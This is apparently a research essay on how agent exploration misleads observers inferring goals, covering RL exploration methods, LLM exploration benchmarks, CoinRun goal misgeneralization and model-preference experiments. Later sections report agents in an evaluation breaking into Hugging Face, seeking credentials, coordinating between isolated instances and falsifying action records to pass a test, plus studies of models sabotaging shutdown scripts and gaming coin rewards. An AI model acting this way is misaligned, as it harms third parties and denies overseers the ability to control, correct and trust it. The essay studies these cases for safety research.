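A researcher can find out when an agent explores by copying and resetting it, but every copy has the same tendencies from training. Training can lead to exploration in several ways. Developers may add randomness to the agent's choices, the agent may learn that gathering information increases its reward, or developers may reward it for novelty. Each of these affects the trained agent differently, and an observer who doesn't know which one caused the exploration can easily misread the agent's goals.

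### Randomness added during training

An agent that always picked what looked best would rarely find out that something else was better. Most exploration methods deal with this by adding random noise, according to *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024). In the ε-greedy method, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action it currently rates highest. The developer can switch off this randomness after training.

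If the developer leaves ε-greedy exploration on, how often the agent makes a mistake doesn't depend on how bad the mistake is. With two options and ε = 0.1, the agent picks the worse one 5% of the time, whether that option is slightly worse or disastrous. An observer who used the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would conclude in both cases that the options differ in value by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

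Another common method adds a bonus for keeping choices varied. The bonus is *k* times the entropy of the agent's choice probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. For a single choice, the probabilities that maximise expected reward plus this bonus are

P(a) ∝ exp(U(a) / k)

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/*k*. The agent has learned these probabilities, so the randomness stays unless the developer makes the agent always take its most probable action. At *k* = 0.01, β is 100, and when one of two options is better by only 0.05, the agent picks it with probability 0.993. Nearly all the remaining randomness is in choices between almost equal options. An observer who watched the agent alternate between two such options might think it was comparing them, even if it has no memory to store a comparison.

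Noise during training can also affect behaviour after the developer switches it off. Suppose a short path runs beside lava for ten steps, and a random action during training is equally likely to go in any of four directions. With ε = 0.1, each step has a 2.5% chance of ending in the lava, or about 22% over the whole path. An agent that learns from these accidents may take a longer route and keep taking it once the noise is gone. An observer might then think that the agent was inspecting something along the longer route, or that it preferred that route for its own sake.

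### Learning when to explore

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many tasks. It has a limited number of moves in each and remembers what has happened in the current one. Training adjusts the agent to raise its total score. Since it doesn't know at the start of a task which actions score well, it can often score higher by using its first few moves to find out. The agent therefore learns to explore even though it gets no reward for exploration itself.

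In the slot-machine example from the last section, trying the unfamiliar machine first gained 8 points on average when the agent had six choices to make. Training on many games like that should therefore favour trying the unfamiliar machine first.

After training, the agent keeps this strategy and the expectations that made it sensible. If someone then uses the agent where new options never give a reward, it may still try each one, and an observer who knows the options are worthless will think it likes novelty. It would be more accurate to model the agent as if it believed it was in one of its training tasks. An observer who infers goals and beliefs jointly can then use the training tasks to set the agent's starting beliefs.

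They also limit what a control experiment can show. An agent that never received hints in training may ignore a message about where the prize is, because it hasn't learned what such messages mean. It would then fail the test by continuing to explore after being given the answer, even if it explored only to get the prize.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested learned strategies on problems small enough that the best strategy is known. They trained neural networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four games with two slot machines, each lasting 20 steps. For the slot machines, they compared rewards rather than individual choices, because several strategies can be equally good. The trained networks did almost exactly as well as the optimal player, and ten training runs from different starting points all approached the same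 behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memory with an optimal player's. In the simpler slot-machine games, an optimal player needs to remember only how often each machine has won and lost. The researchers could translate the networks' memory into the optimal player's quite accurately, but the reverse sometimes worked badly. They suspect the networks store more than necessary. For example, a network may remember heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads differently, even though they are the same evidence about a coin.

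An observer could reasonably treat these agents as ideal information-seekers. But Mikulik and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, the network may be unable to represent the best strategy, or training may not reach it.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that optimal agents of this kind maximize only average reward and treat unknown odds as if they were known. It describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge. Such an agent might avoid an unfamiliar option that an ideal information-seeker would try, so an observer would also have to infer the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

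*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to agents built on language models. It reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. In *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the agent plays several episodes and keeps a record of them, but the training objective is the reward from the last episode, so training doesn't directly penalize losing an early one. An observer who saw only the early episodes might conclude that the agent didn't care about winning.

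### Rewards for novelty

In some games, an agent can act at random for a long time without receiving any reward. Developers can give it a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) bases this reward on how badly the agent predicts the result of its own action. The agent predicts features it has learned to extract from the image rather than every pixel. These features are meant to leave out anything that can't affect the agent.

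Random network distillation, introduced by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers. *HAC Explore* (2021) describes the bonus as proportional to the squared error:

bonus(s) ∝ ‖f_θ(s) − f̂(s)‖²

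Here *s* is the agent's situation, *f̂* is the fixed network and *f*_θ is the one that learns. If the fixed network outputs (3, 1) for a room and the learning network predicts (1, 0), the squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. After many visits the prediction might be (2.9, 1.1), with an error of 0.02. The outputs have no meaning in themselves, but a lower error roughly indicates a more familiar room.

Training then maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus. With this method, Burda and colleagues' agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard for reinforcement learning, without seeing any demonstrations. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) later did better than both earlier methods on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. Developers now also use curiosity bonuses to train language models, with methods such as CDE, which *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*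 (2026) cites.

A thought experiment called the noisy-television problem illustrates the best-known flaw of these bonuses. The agent comes across a screen that shows a new random image at every step. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 1 for each new image it sees and each new room it enters. A prize worth 10 lies beyond 20 new rooms. In 100 steps, the agent can earn 100 by watching the television, but only 30 by walking to the prize and stopping there. It will learn to stand in front of the screen, even though the images give it no useful information.

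While training continues, the agent is drawn to the television because the screen is unpredictable. If the screen began to repeat the same ten pictures, the agent would eventually learn them and wander off. It might also leave the television for a noisy radio. An observer would probably conclude that the agent likes television. This is partly right, since training did reward watching, but it would mislead the observer about what the agent would do elsewhere.

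The finished agent's behavior is harder to predict, because the training program supplies the bonus only during training. By the end of training, the bonus for ordinary rooms has usually faded, leaving the task reward to shape the agent's behavior there. The television's bonus lasts until training ends, so the agent may keep watching afterward. Without further learning, it might even keep standing in front of a blank screen, if it learned to approach screens. A researcher could test this by switching the television off.

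Better-designed exploration bonuses make agents less attracted to noise. Pathak and colleagues' features should leave out a television that the agent can't affect, though this may not help if the agent can change the channel. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* uses a bonus for errors in predicting future reward, so a noisy screen attracts the agent only if the noise affects how much reward the agent gets.

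### How well do current language models explore?

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a simulated search for the best protein. Each model chose from 160,000 candidates and could make 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. Only 7% of the candidates worked, and the simulation rejected requests to measure the rest. Readings were noisy, so the models had to choose between testing a new candidate and re-testing one that looked good. Karim and Keon used one computer-generated set of candidates and two sets based on real protein data, including GB1.

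The table shows how often each model re-tested a candidate and the true value of its final choice. The best possible value is 8.76. The simple rule re-tests its best candidate a set number of times each round and otherwise tries small changes to it.

| Strategy | Re-tests, generated | Final choice, generated | Re-tests, GB1 | Final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
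| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Every model did worse than the simple rule on the generated set, though Karim and Keon had tuned the rule's number of re-tests after the fact. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of only 3.9 different candidates per search, and DeepSeek V3.1 tested only 2.4.

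Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 still used between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests when the readings were exact and a second one could add nothing. All three re-tested less when Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, so apparently they had run out of new candidates worth trying. On GB1, the list also brought Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 most of the way to the simple rule's final choice. An observer who assumes that an agent has considered every option open to it might mistake this re-testing for a preference.

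Models can do much better on realistic problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate, fixed agent wrote and ran the code. At least two experts attempted each task, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measures both how well a model explores and how well it interprets results. These models could also keep notes, whereas Karim and Keon's had no tools and saw only a record of their earlier measurements.

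*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from interpreting it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to say which button was the odd one out. The presses themselves earned nothing, so the only reason to press a button was to learn about it. People were right about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best models, compared with 68% for a perfect player.

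Letting models reason at length reduced the losses from misinterpreting evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the losses from choosing buttons poorly by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models interpreted evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. Turning extended reasoning on or off can greatly change a model's behaviour. Without it, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen, so an observer who watched it only in that mode might think it didn't care about the answer.

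Training on tasks can also reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 steps to explore three simulated environments without a task, then measured what share of the important places, objects and facts the models discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%. The small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5%, which fell to 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks.

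When Ye and colleagues alternated this training with sessions that rewarded discovery, the model also succeeded at the tasks more often, 77.2% of the time instead of 73.9%. In failed attempts, agents trained only on tasks often kept repeating an invalid action. An observer could easily mistake this for determination to get the action's intended result.

Earlier models explored poorly too. In 2023, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 the Horizon Task, which compares short and long games, and found no sign of directed exploration. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested whether models explore when they learn only from their prompt. Only GPT-4 did so satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of its past choices.

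### Choosing without comparing

Too little exploration misleads an observer in a different way from too much. An agent may pick the same option every time while knowing almost nothing about the others, so an observer who infers that it prefers that option may be wrong.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a language model hand each arithmetic question to one of two assistants. One assistant was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 runs of 50 questions each, GPT-5, GPT-4 and a smaller Qwen model tended to settle on one assistant, often the worse one, within the first few questions and stay with it.

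The better assistant is hard to identify in this task. A model that tries each assistant once and keeps the one that did better, tossing a coin if they tie, will keep the worse one 45% of the time. Even after 25 questions each, the better assistant has only about a 72% chance of being ahead. Always choosing the worse assistant gives, on average, only five fewer correct answers in 50 than always choosing the better one, so settling early is not a terrible strategy here.

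The agent's record of choices is still very misleading. If an observer uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and treats 50 choices of the worse assistant as 50 separate, informed decisions, the evidence favors a preference worth 1 over indifference by about 180 million to 1. If the agent instead made one decision after a lucky answer and then repeated it, the evidence is only about 1.5 to 1. The observer should check how often the agent tried the other assistant, then show it good results from that assistant and see whether it switches.

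The order of the options can start a false preference. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model to choose 100 times between planets X and Y, each with a 25% chance of gold. The models almost always began with X, which came first in the prompt. In 90% to 97% of runs at the least random setting, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time.

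Making the models' output more random didn't produce useful exploration. When one planet had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, Gemini 2.5 chose the better one 98% of the time at the least random setting but only 65% at the most random. These models had to answer with a single character and couldn't reason first, so the results may not apply to current models that can reason before answering.

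In searches with many possible answers, an agent may never see the best option. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents could find the item someone was referring to in conversation. In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failures, the agent never came across the right item. When it did come across the item, it chose correctly 87% to 91% of the time. An observer who assumed that an agent had failed because it rejected the right item would therefore usually be wrong.

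### Was the CoinRun agent looking for the coin?

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent still acts capably in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

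Perhaps the agent did want the coin and ran right to look for it at the end of the level, where it had always been in training. When no coin is in view, running right fits a search for the coin just as well as a tendency to move right.

The two explanations differ once the coin comes into view, because an agent searching for it should then go and get it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and showed an agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain sight behind the agent. This is hard to explain as a search unless the agent can't recognise a coin that isn't at the end of the level. In that case it is looking for something like a coin beside a wall, rather than for the coin in the ordinary sense.

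Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, just by running into it. An agent they later trained to pursue the coin in such levels got it in 71.7%. The original agent's success rate was only about a fifth of the way from the simple program's to the coin-seeker's. Armstrong and colleagues think it may have beaten the program just by avoiding monsters and lava.

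Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it and reach the end. Their agent did so somewhat less often, so it may have had a weak tendency to collect coins, though clearly not one strong enough to make it turn back for them.

The agent's critic, which estimates future reward during training, was tested on 950 images from different stages of levels. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. This is only indirect evidence against the search explanation, because a separate part, the actor, chooses the actions and can behave differently from the critic.

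Such a difference appeared in a test where the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Langosco and colleagues reasonably conclude that the actor wasn't heading for the wall. But an agent that didn't find the coin in its usual place might also keep going to look for it, so this result doesn't distinguish searching for the coin from a preference for moving right.

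The agent had no memory and saw only the current image, so it couldn't carry out a search that required keeping track of where it had looked or remembering a coin that had gone out of view. It could still have followed a simpler rule, such as going right until a coin appeared and then taking it. The only evidence against that rule is how the agent behaved when coins were visible.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed far fewer coins when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins throughout the level. The agent may have come to pursue the coin instead of the end of the level, or it may have learned to recognise coins in new places. These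 results therefore don't settle what the original agent was doing.

A cleaner test would start the agent in the middle of a level, with a coin in view a few steps to its left and open ground to its right. The researcher could run the same level with and without the coin and compare the agent's first moves. An agent looking for coins should go left only when the coin is there, while one that just moves right should go right both times.

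## How should investigative behaviour by language-model agents be read?

Observers of the CoinRun agent had little evidence beyond its movements. Language-model agents often write out some of their reasoning before acting, and researchers can question them or reword their instructions. But these agents also open files, read documents and try things out, so an observer still has to work out whether an agent wanted the thing it examined or the information it could get from it.

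### Rooms full of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) looked for stable preferences in language models as a possible measure of the models' welfare. They asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings of the question 100 times each. When asked what they would most like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 repeatedly named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7's answers were more mixed.

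Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks such as making lists, and one had criticism of the model. The model could enter a room, read and answer a letter, go back to the hallway or wait. Tagliabue and Dung took the share of letters a model read in each room as a measure of its preferences.

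A model in a new environment might enter rooms just to see what is inside, so Tagliabue and Dung began each session with a tour. The model saw the first 25 words of every letter and wrote a short description of each room, which it could consult for the rest of the session.

In some sessions, entering a room was free throughout. In others, the model had to pay to enter a room after it had read four letters: 20 coins for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. It had 200 coins to spend. In a third version, the model earned coins for entering a room instead, receiving 2 for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism. Each model did ten sessions of each version. The table gives the average number of letters read per session in two of the rooms, calculated from the session records.

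| Model | Free entry: favourites / criticism | Paid entry: favourites / criticism | Rewarded entry: favourites / criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 2.7 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

When entry was free, Opus 4 read about two letters in each of the other three rooms. If we count two letters per room as exploration, nearly all the rest of its reading was on its favourite topics. Sonnet 4 favoured those topics even more strongly. It is hard to explain either result as exploration, especially after the tour.

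In four of its ten free sessions, Sonnet 3.7 read exactly two letters in every room, which looks like a survey. It usually stopped after five or six minutes with a message that it had answered all the letters, though it had read only about 10 of the 80. In trial runs, when Tagliabue and Dung told it how many of a room's 20 letters it had read, it finished each room before moving on. When they told it that there were 80 letters in total, it treated this as an instruction to read them all. Its reading seems to have depended on how it interpreted its task, so we can't conclude that it liked all the topics equally.

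The tour told the models what each room was about, but not how each letter continued. After 25 words, there is little left to learn from a request to list some facts, while a letter about consciousness could continue in many different ways. A model that opened whichever letter it could learn most from might also prefer the favourites room. Wanting to learn about consciousness for its own sake would be a real preference, but we would expect a model with that preference to lose interest in letters it had already read.

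Opus 4's choice to read harsh letters can also be interpreted in more than one way. It reported that the letters made it uncomfortable but gave it insight into its own nature. If that account is right, it read them to learn from them, and an observer who inferred that it liked criticism would be mistaken.

Tagliabue and Dung argue that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 must have valued their favourite topics highly, because they kept choosing them when they cost ten times as much as criticism. But a payment shows how much an agent values something only if the agent cares about what it gives up, and nobody had told the models what the coins were for, as Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge. A model could also pay 20 coins once to enter a room and then read every letter inside. In every paid session with a recorded final balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins. It also read more letters per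 session when entry cost coins than when it was free (16.6 against 10.7), although charging for something normally reduces its use.

The models found a similar flaw in the rewards. They could collect coins by entering and leaving the criticism room without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 earned an average of 1,150 coins per session, which takes at least 57 entries at 20 coins each, but it read fewer than six critical letters. Someone who counted visits would wrongly conclude that it strongly liked being criticised, and counting the letters it read avoids most of this error.

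A better test would let a model read every letter in full before choosing. The researchers could then ask it to choose between a new coding problem and a letter about consciousness that it had already answered. A model that likes the topic should often choose the familiar letter, while one that wants to learn should choose the coding problem. To measure how strong the preference is, they could make the model give up something it needs for each letter, such as some of the actions it has left to complete another task.

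### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must retrieve a secret code from a program using one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be beaten that way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

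METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

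METR had an AI model label the motives in the records of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
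| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to beat | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scoring program, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or earlier attempts. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The most common label also covers both learning how the scoring works and getting access to the scoring program, which an agent could then tamper with. The original account was therefore more incomplete than wrong.

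The best evidence for an information motive is that the agents could already generate the secret codes themselves. They had worked out how within hours of starting to communicate, so a list of the codes would have been useless to them. They didn't submit the codes because they thought the scoring program would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, in which case there was no proper solution to steal. By the value-of-information formula, details of the scoring could have changed what these agents did next, but an answer key couldn't have.

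The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI hadn't included any such check, and METR thinks the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. An observer who knew this and assumed the agents knew it too would see days of pointless effort and might conclude that they enjoyed hacking. This is the full-knowledge error again, and reading the agents' written reasoning corrects it.

Wanting to know how a test is scored doesn't in itself imply an intention to cheat, since a student may read a marking scheme to write a better essay. But these agents were already working on ways to make a forbidden result look legitimate, including by falsifying the record of their own actions, so for them information about the scoring was a means of getting a pass they hadn't earned.

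Even so, some agents wanted more than a pass for themselves. METR found agents near the end of their computing budgets that set up experiments on the scoring program whose results would arrive only after the agents had submitted their work and shut down, too late to help their own scores. Some wrote that they were doing this for the other agents. Agents in other risky experiments reasoned that their own chances were already ruined, so they had little to lose. The agents may also have learned to cooperate in training, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

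One agent decided whether to run such an experiment much as the two-box agent decides whether to peek. It estimated that a planned trick would help in less than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of spoiling the agent's own result, so it dropped the plan.

An agent that wants information could still have any of several goals. One that only wants to pass should have no further interest in Hugging Face once it has passed. One that wants to help the group might continue for as long as other agents need something. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials are harder to predict, because such things are useful for almost any goal.

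Wanting only to find something out doesn't excuse an agent's behaviour, because the value of information doesn't account for harm to others. When an agent decides whether a search is worthwhile, it counts only the downsides it cares about, so it ignores Hugging Face's losses unless it gives them some weight. Searching can also do more damage than stealing a known file, because an agent that doesn't know where the answer is may open everything. According to METR, the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

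Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

If the agents wanted information about the scoring, they should have lost interest when Hugging Face turned out to have none. One of the leading agents seems to have lost interest after others found no connection to the test, though its record ends soon afterwards. The attack as a whole also died down, but a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish, so the decline is weak evidence about their motives.

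In a cleaner test, researchers would restart copies of the agents from just before the attack, in a simulated network, and tell some of them exactly how the scoring works. Copies that wanted only this information should leave the simulated Hugging Face alone. But if they learned that nobody checks how they got the code, they would probably submit it at once, so the information would prevent the break-in without making them more honest. Researchers could therefore tell other copies that there is a check and exactly what it looks for. Any of these copies that still broke in would want something more than a description of the scoring, such as a way to change it.

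METR couldn't run such a test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal research prototype never meant for release. The other 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Resisting shutdown or reading the instructions?

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models, when told they were about to be shut down, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and continued their task. This behaviour naturally raises the suspicion that such models want to survive.

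In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this with a similar set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time, solve them, and submit its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut down the machine. If the model complied, it couldn't submit its answers. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and recorded how often the model made the next request immediately.

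| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The first two figures, 93% and 16%, are easy to misread because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as non-compliant unless the model complied immediately. A model that listed the files, read the shutdown script and then complied would count as non-compliant. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The two figures therefore include runs in which the model looked around, saved its work or tried to submit early, as well as some in which it tried to disable the script by renaming it or removing its permission to run. Curiosity could explain why a model read the script,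 but not easily why it tried to disable it.

The model's written reasoning suggested two motives. In the version with the advance instruction, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least avoid losing its work. It also often wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. An AI judge found such thoughts in 33% of the non-compliant runs without the advance instruction and in 89% of those with it, which were fewer. In the discussion below the post, a member of the team compares the situation to an escape room where a voice warns that taking the key will end the game, and a player might well assume that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

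Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. The last row of the table is the best evidence against a wish to survive, because a model with that wish should also resist after finishing its work. Gemini never resisted at that point in 1,000 runs, which puts the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never did either, in 500 runs each. Both also complied every time with the clarified instructions, even when notified that they would be wiped.

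The clarified instructions are weaker evidence about why the model looked around. An agent can be uncertain about what someone has asked it to do, or about the world, such as whether the script will really turn off the machine. The new wording settled only what the user wanted, but it also made the facts about the world irrelevant, because nothing in the script could now change what the model should do. The model would therefore stop reading the script whether it had been trying to learn what the user wanted or what would happen. The result shows that a clear order was enough to outweigh the model's other motives, but it doesn't show what those motives were.

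A mild preference for staying on would also not show up in these results if a clear instruction always overrode it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, and say only that the set-up is too noisy to measure such a preference.

Palisade's researchers have replied that they never claimed to have found a survival drive. They agree that the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete the task. They disagree about the extent to which clear instructions solve the problem, because such instructions didn't eliminate resistance in every model Palisade tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own set-up and found that it worked less well than their wording.

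Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Their behaviour varied with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

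Both sides therefore agree that wording has a large effect. Palisade's researchers add that someone who searches enough can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour. Removing a behaviour this way doesn't show what caused it.

One critic in the discussion of the Google DeepMind post thinks "ambiguity" is the wrong explanation, because being turned off makes almost any task harder to complete. A capable agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its task is, and a clear order merely outweighs that reason. Nanda replies that it matters whether the goal comes from the user's instructions or from the model itself. If it comes from the instructions, the user can add a rule that shutdown always takes priority. They disagree more about whether such rules will keep working as models become more capable than about what Gemini did.

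The missing experiment would leave the instructions in conflict and change only the information the model has. The researchers could show the model the whole script, save its answers automatically, and let it ask the user which instruction matters more. They should then count reading, asking, saving and disabling separately. If the model is unsure what the user wants, it should ask. If it opens the script only to learn what it does, it should have no reason to open it after being shown the contents. Disabling the script without asking, even though the answers are safe, would be much harder to explain as confusion or curiosity.

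### What does written reasoning add?

Written reasoning is most useful for revealing what an agent believed. The agents' actions at Hugging Face would have given little hint that they imagined a check that didn't exist, and a list of Gemini's commands couldn't have shown that it thought it was solving a puzzle. *Model Incrimination* argues that troubling behaviour can't establish bad intent by itself, because confusion can produce the same behaviour. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise notes that seemingly concerning behaviour often has a benign explanation.

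An agent's reasoning can also rule out confusion as an explanation for its behaviour. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), models that cheated in its evaluations knew that cheating went against users' intentions.

An agent's own explanation of its behaviour is less reliable about motives. In one of Tagliabue and Dung's rewarded sessions, Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 coins, mostly by repeatedly returning to the criticism room. It wrote that it felt compelled to return and confront voices that questioned its authenticity, but by then it had stopped reading the letters. An observer who trusted this explanation would have thought Sonnet 4 was seeking self-knowledge when it was collecting coins.

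Models may also judge their own actions more kindly than another agent's. In one test discussed in *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when researchers asked about it as the model's own action, but never when it was shown the same record as an outside observer.

Small changes in a request can alter what a model reports about itself. Tagliabue and Dung gave Opus 4 a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. It averaged 178 on the ordinary version and 204 when they asked it to put its answers in a code block, while repeated runs of the same version typically varied by only about 5 points. The code block had nothing to do with wellbeing, so the difference is a reason to be careful about treating a model's description of its own state as a direct measurement of that state.

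An agent that expects someone to read its reasoning may deliberately omit or change parts of it. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its records were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% had done so in small tests. They showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scoring program wouldn't look at it. That makes their reasoning more believable in this case.

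People who study the reasoning can also introduce errors. METR had far too much text to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR warns that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful as a source of explanations to test than as proof of any of them. *Why did my model do that* reports that changing the prompt or the environment was by far the most effective way to check an explanation, but it can be hard to tell what a change altered. The clarified shutdown instructions had this problem. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that conflicting instructions and hints in the environment can produce behaviour that seems to reveal a motive but comes from the set-up.

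Sonnet 4's account of its visits to the criticism room is easier to check, because Tagliabue and Dung also ran sessions without coins. If criticism had drawn it back, it should have sought out criticism in those sessions too. It read an average of 2.3 critical letters in them, compared with 9.8 letters on its favourite topics.
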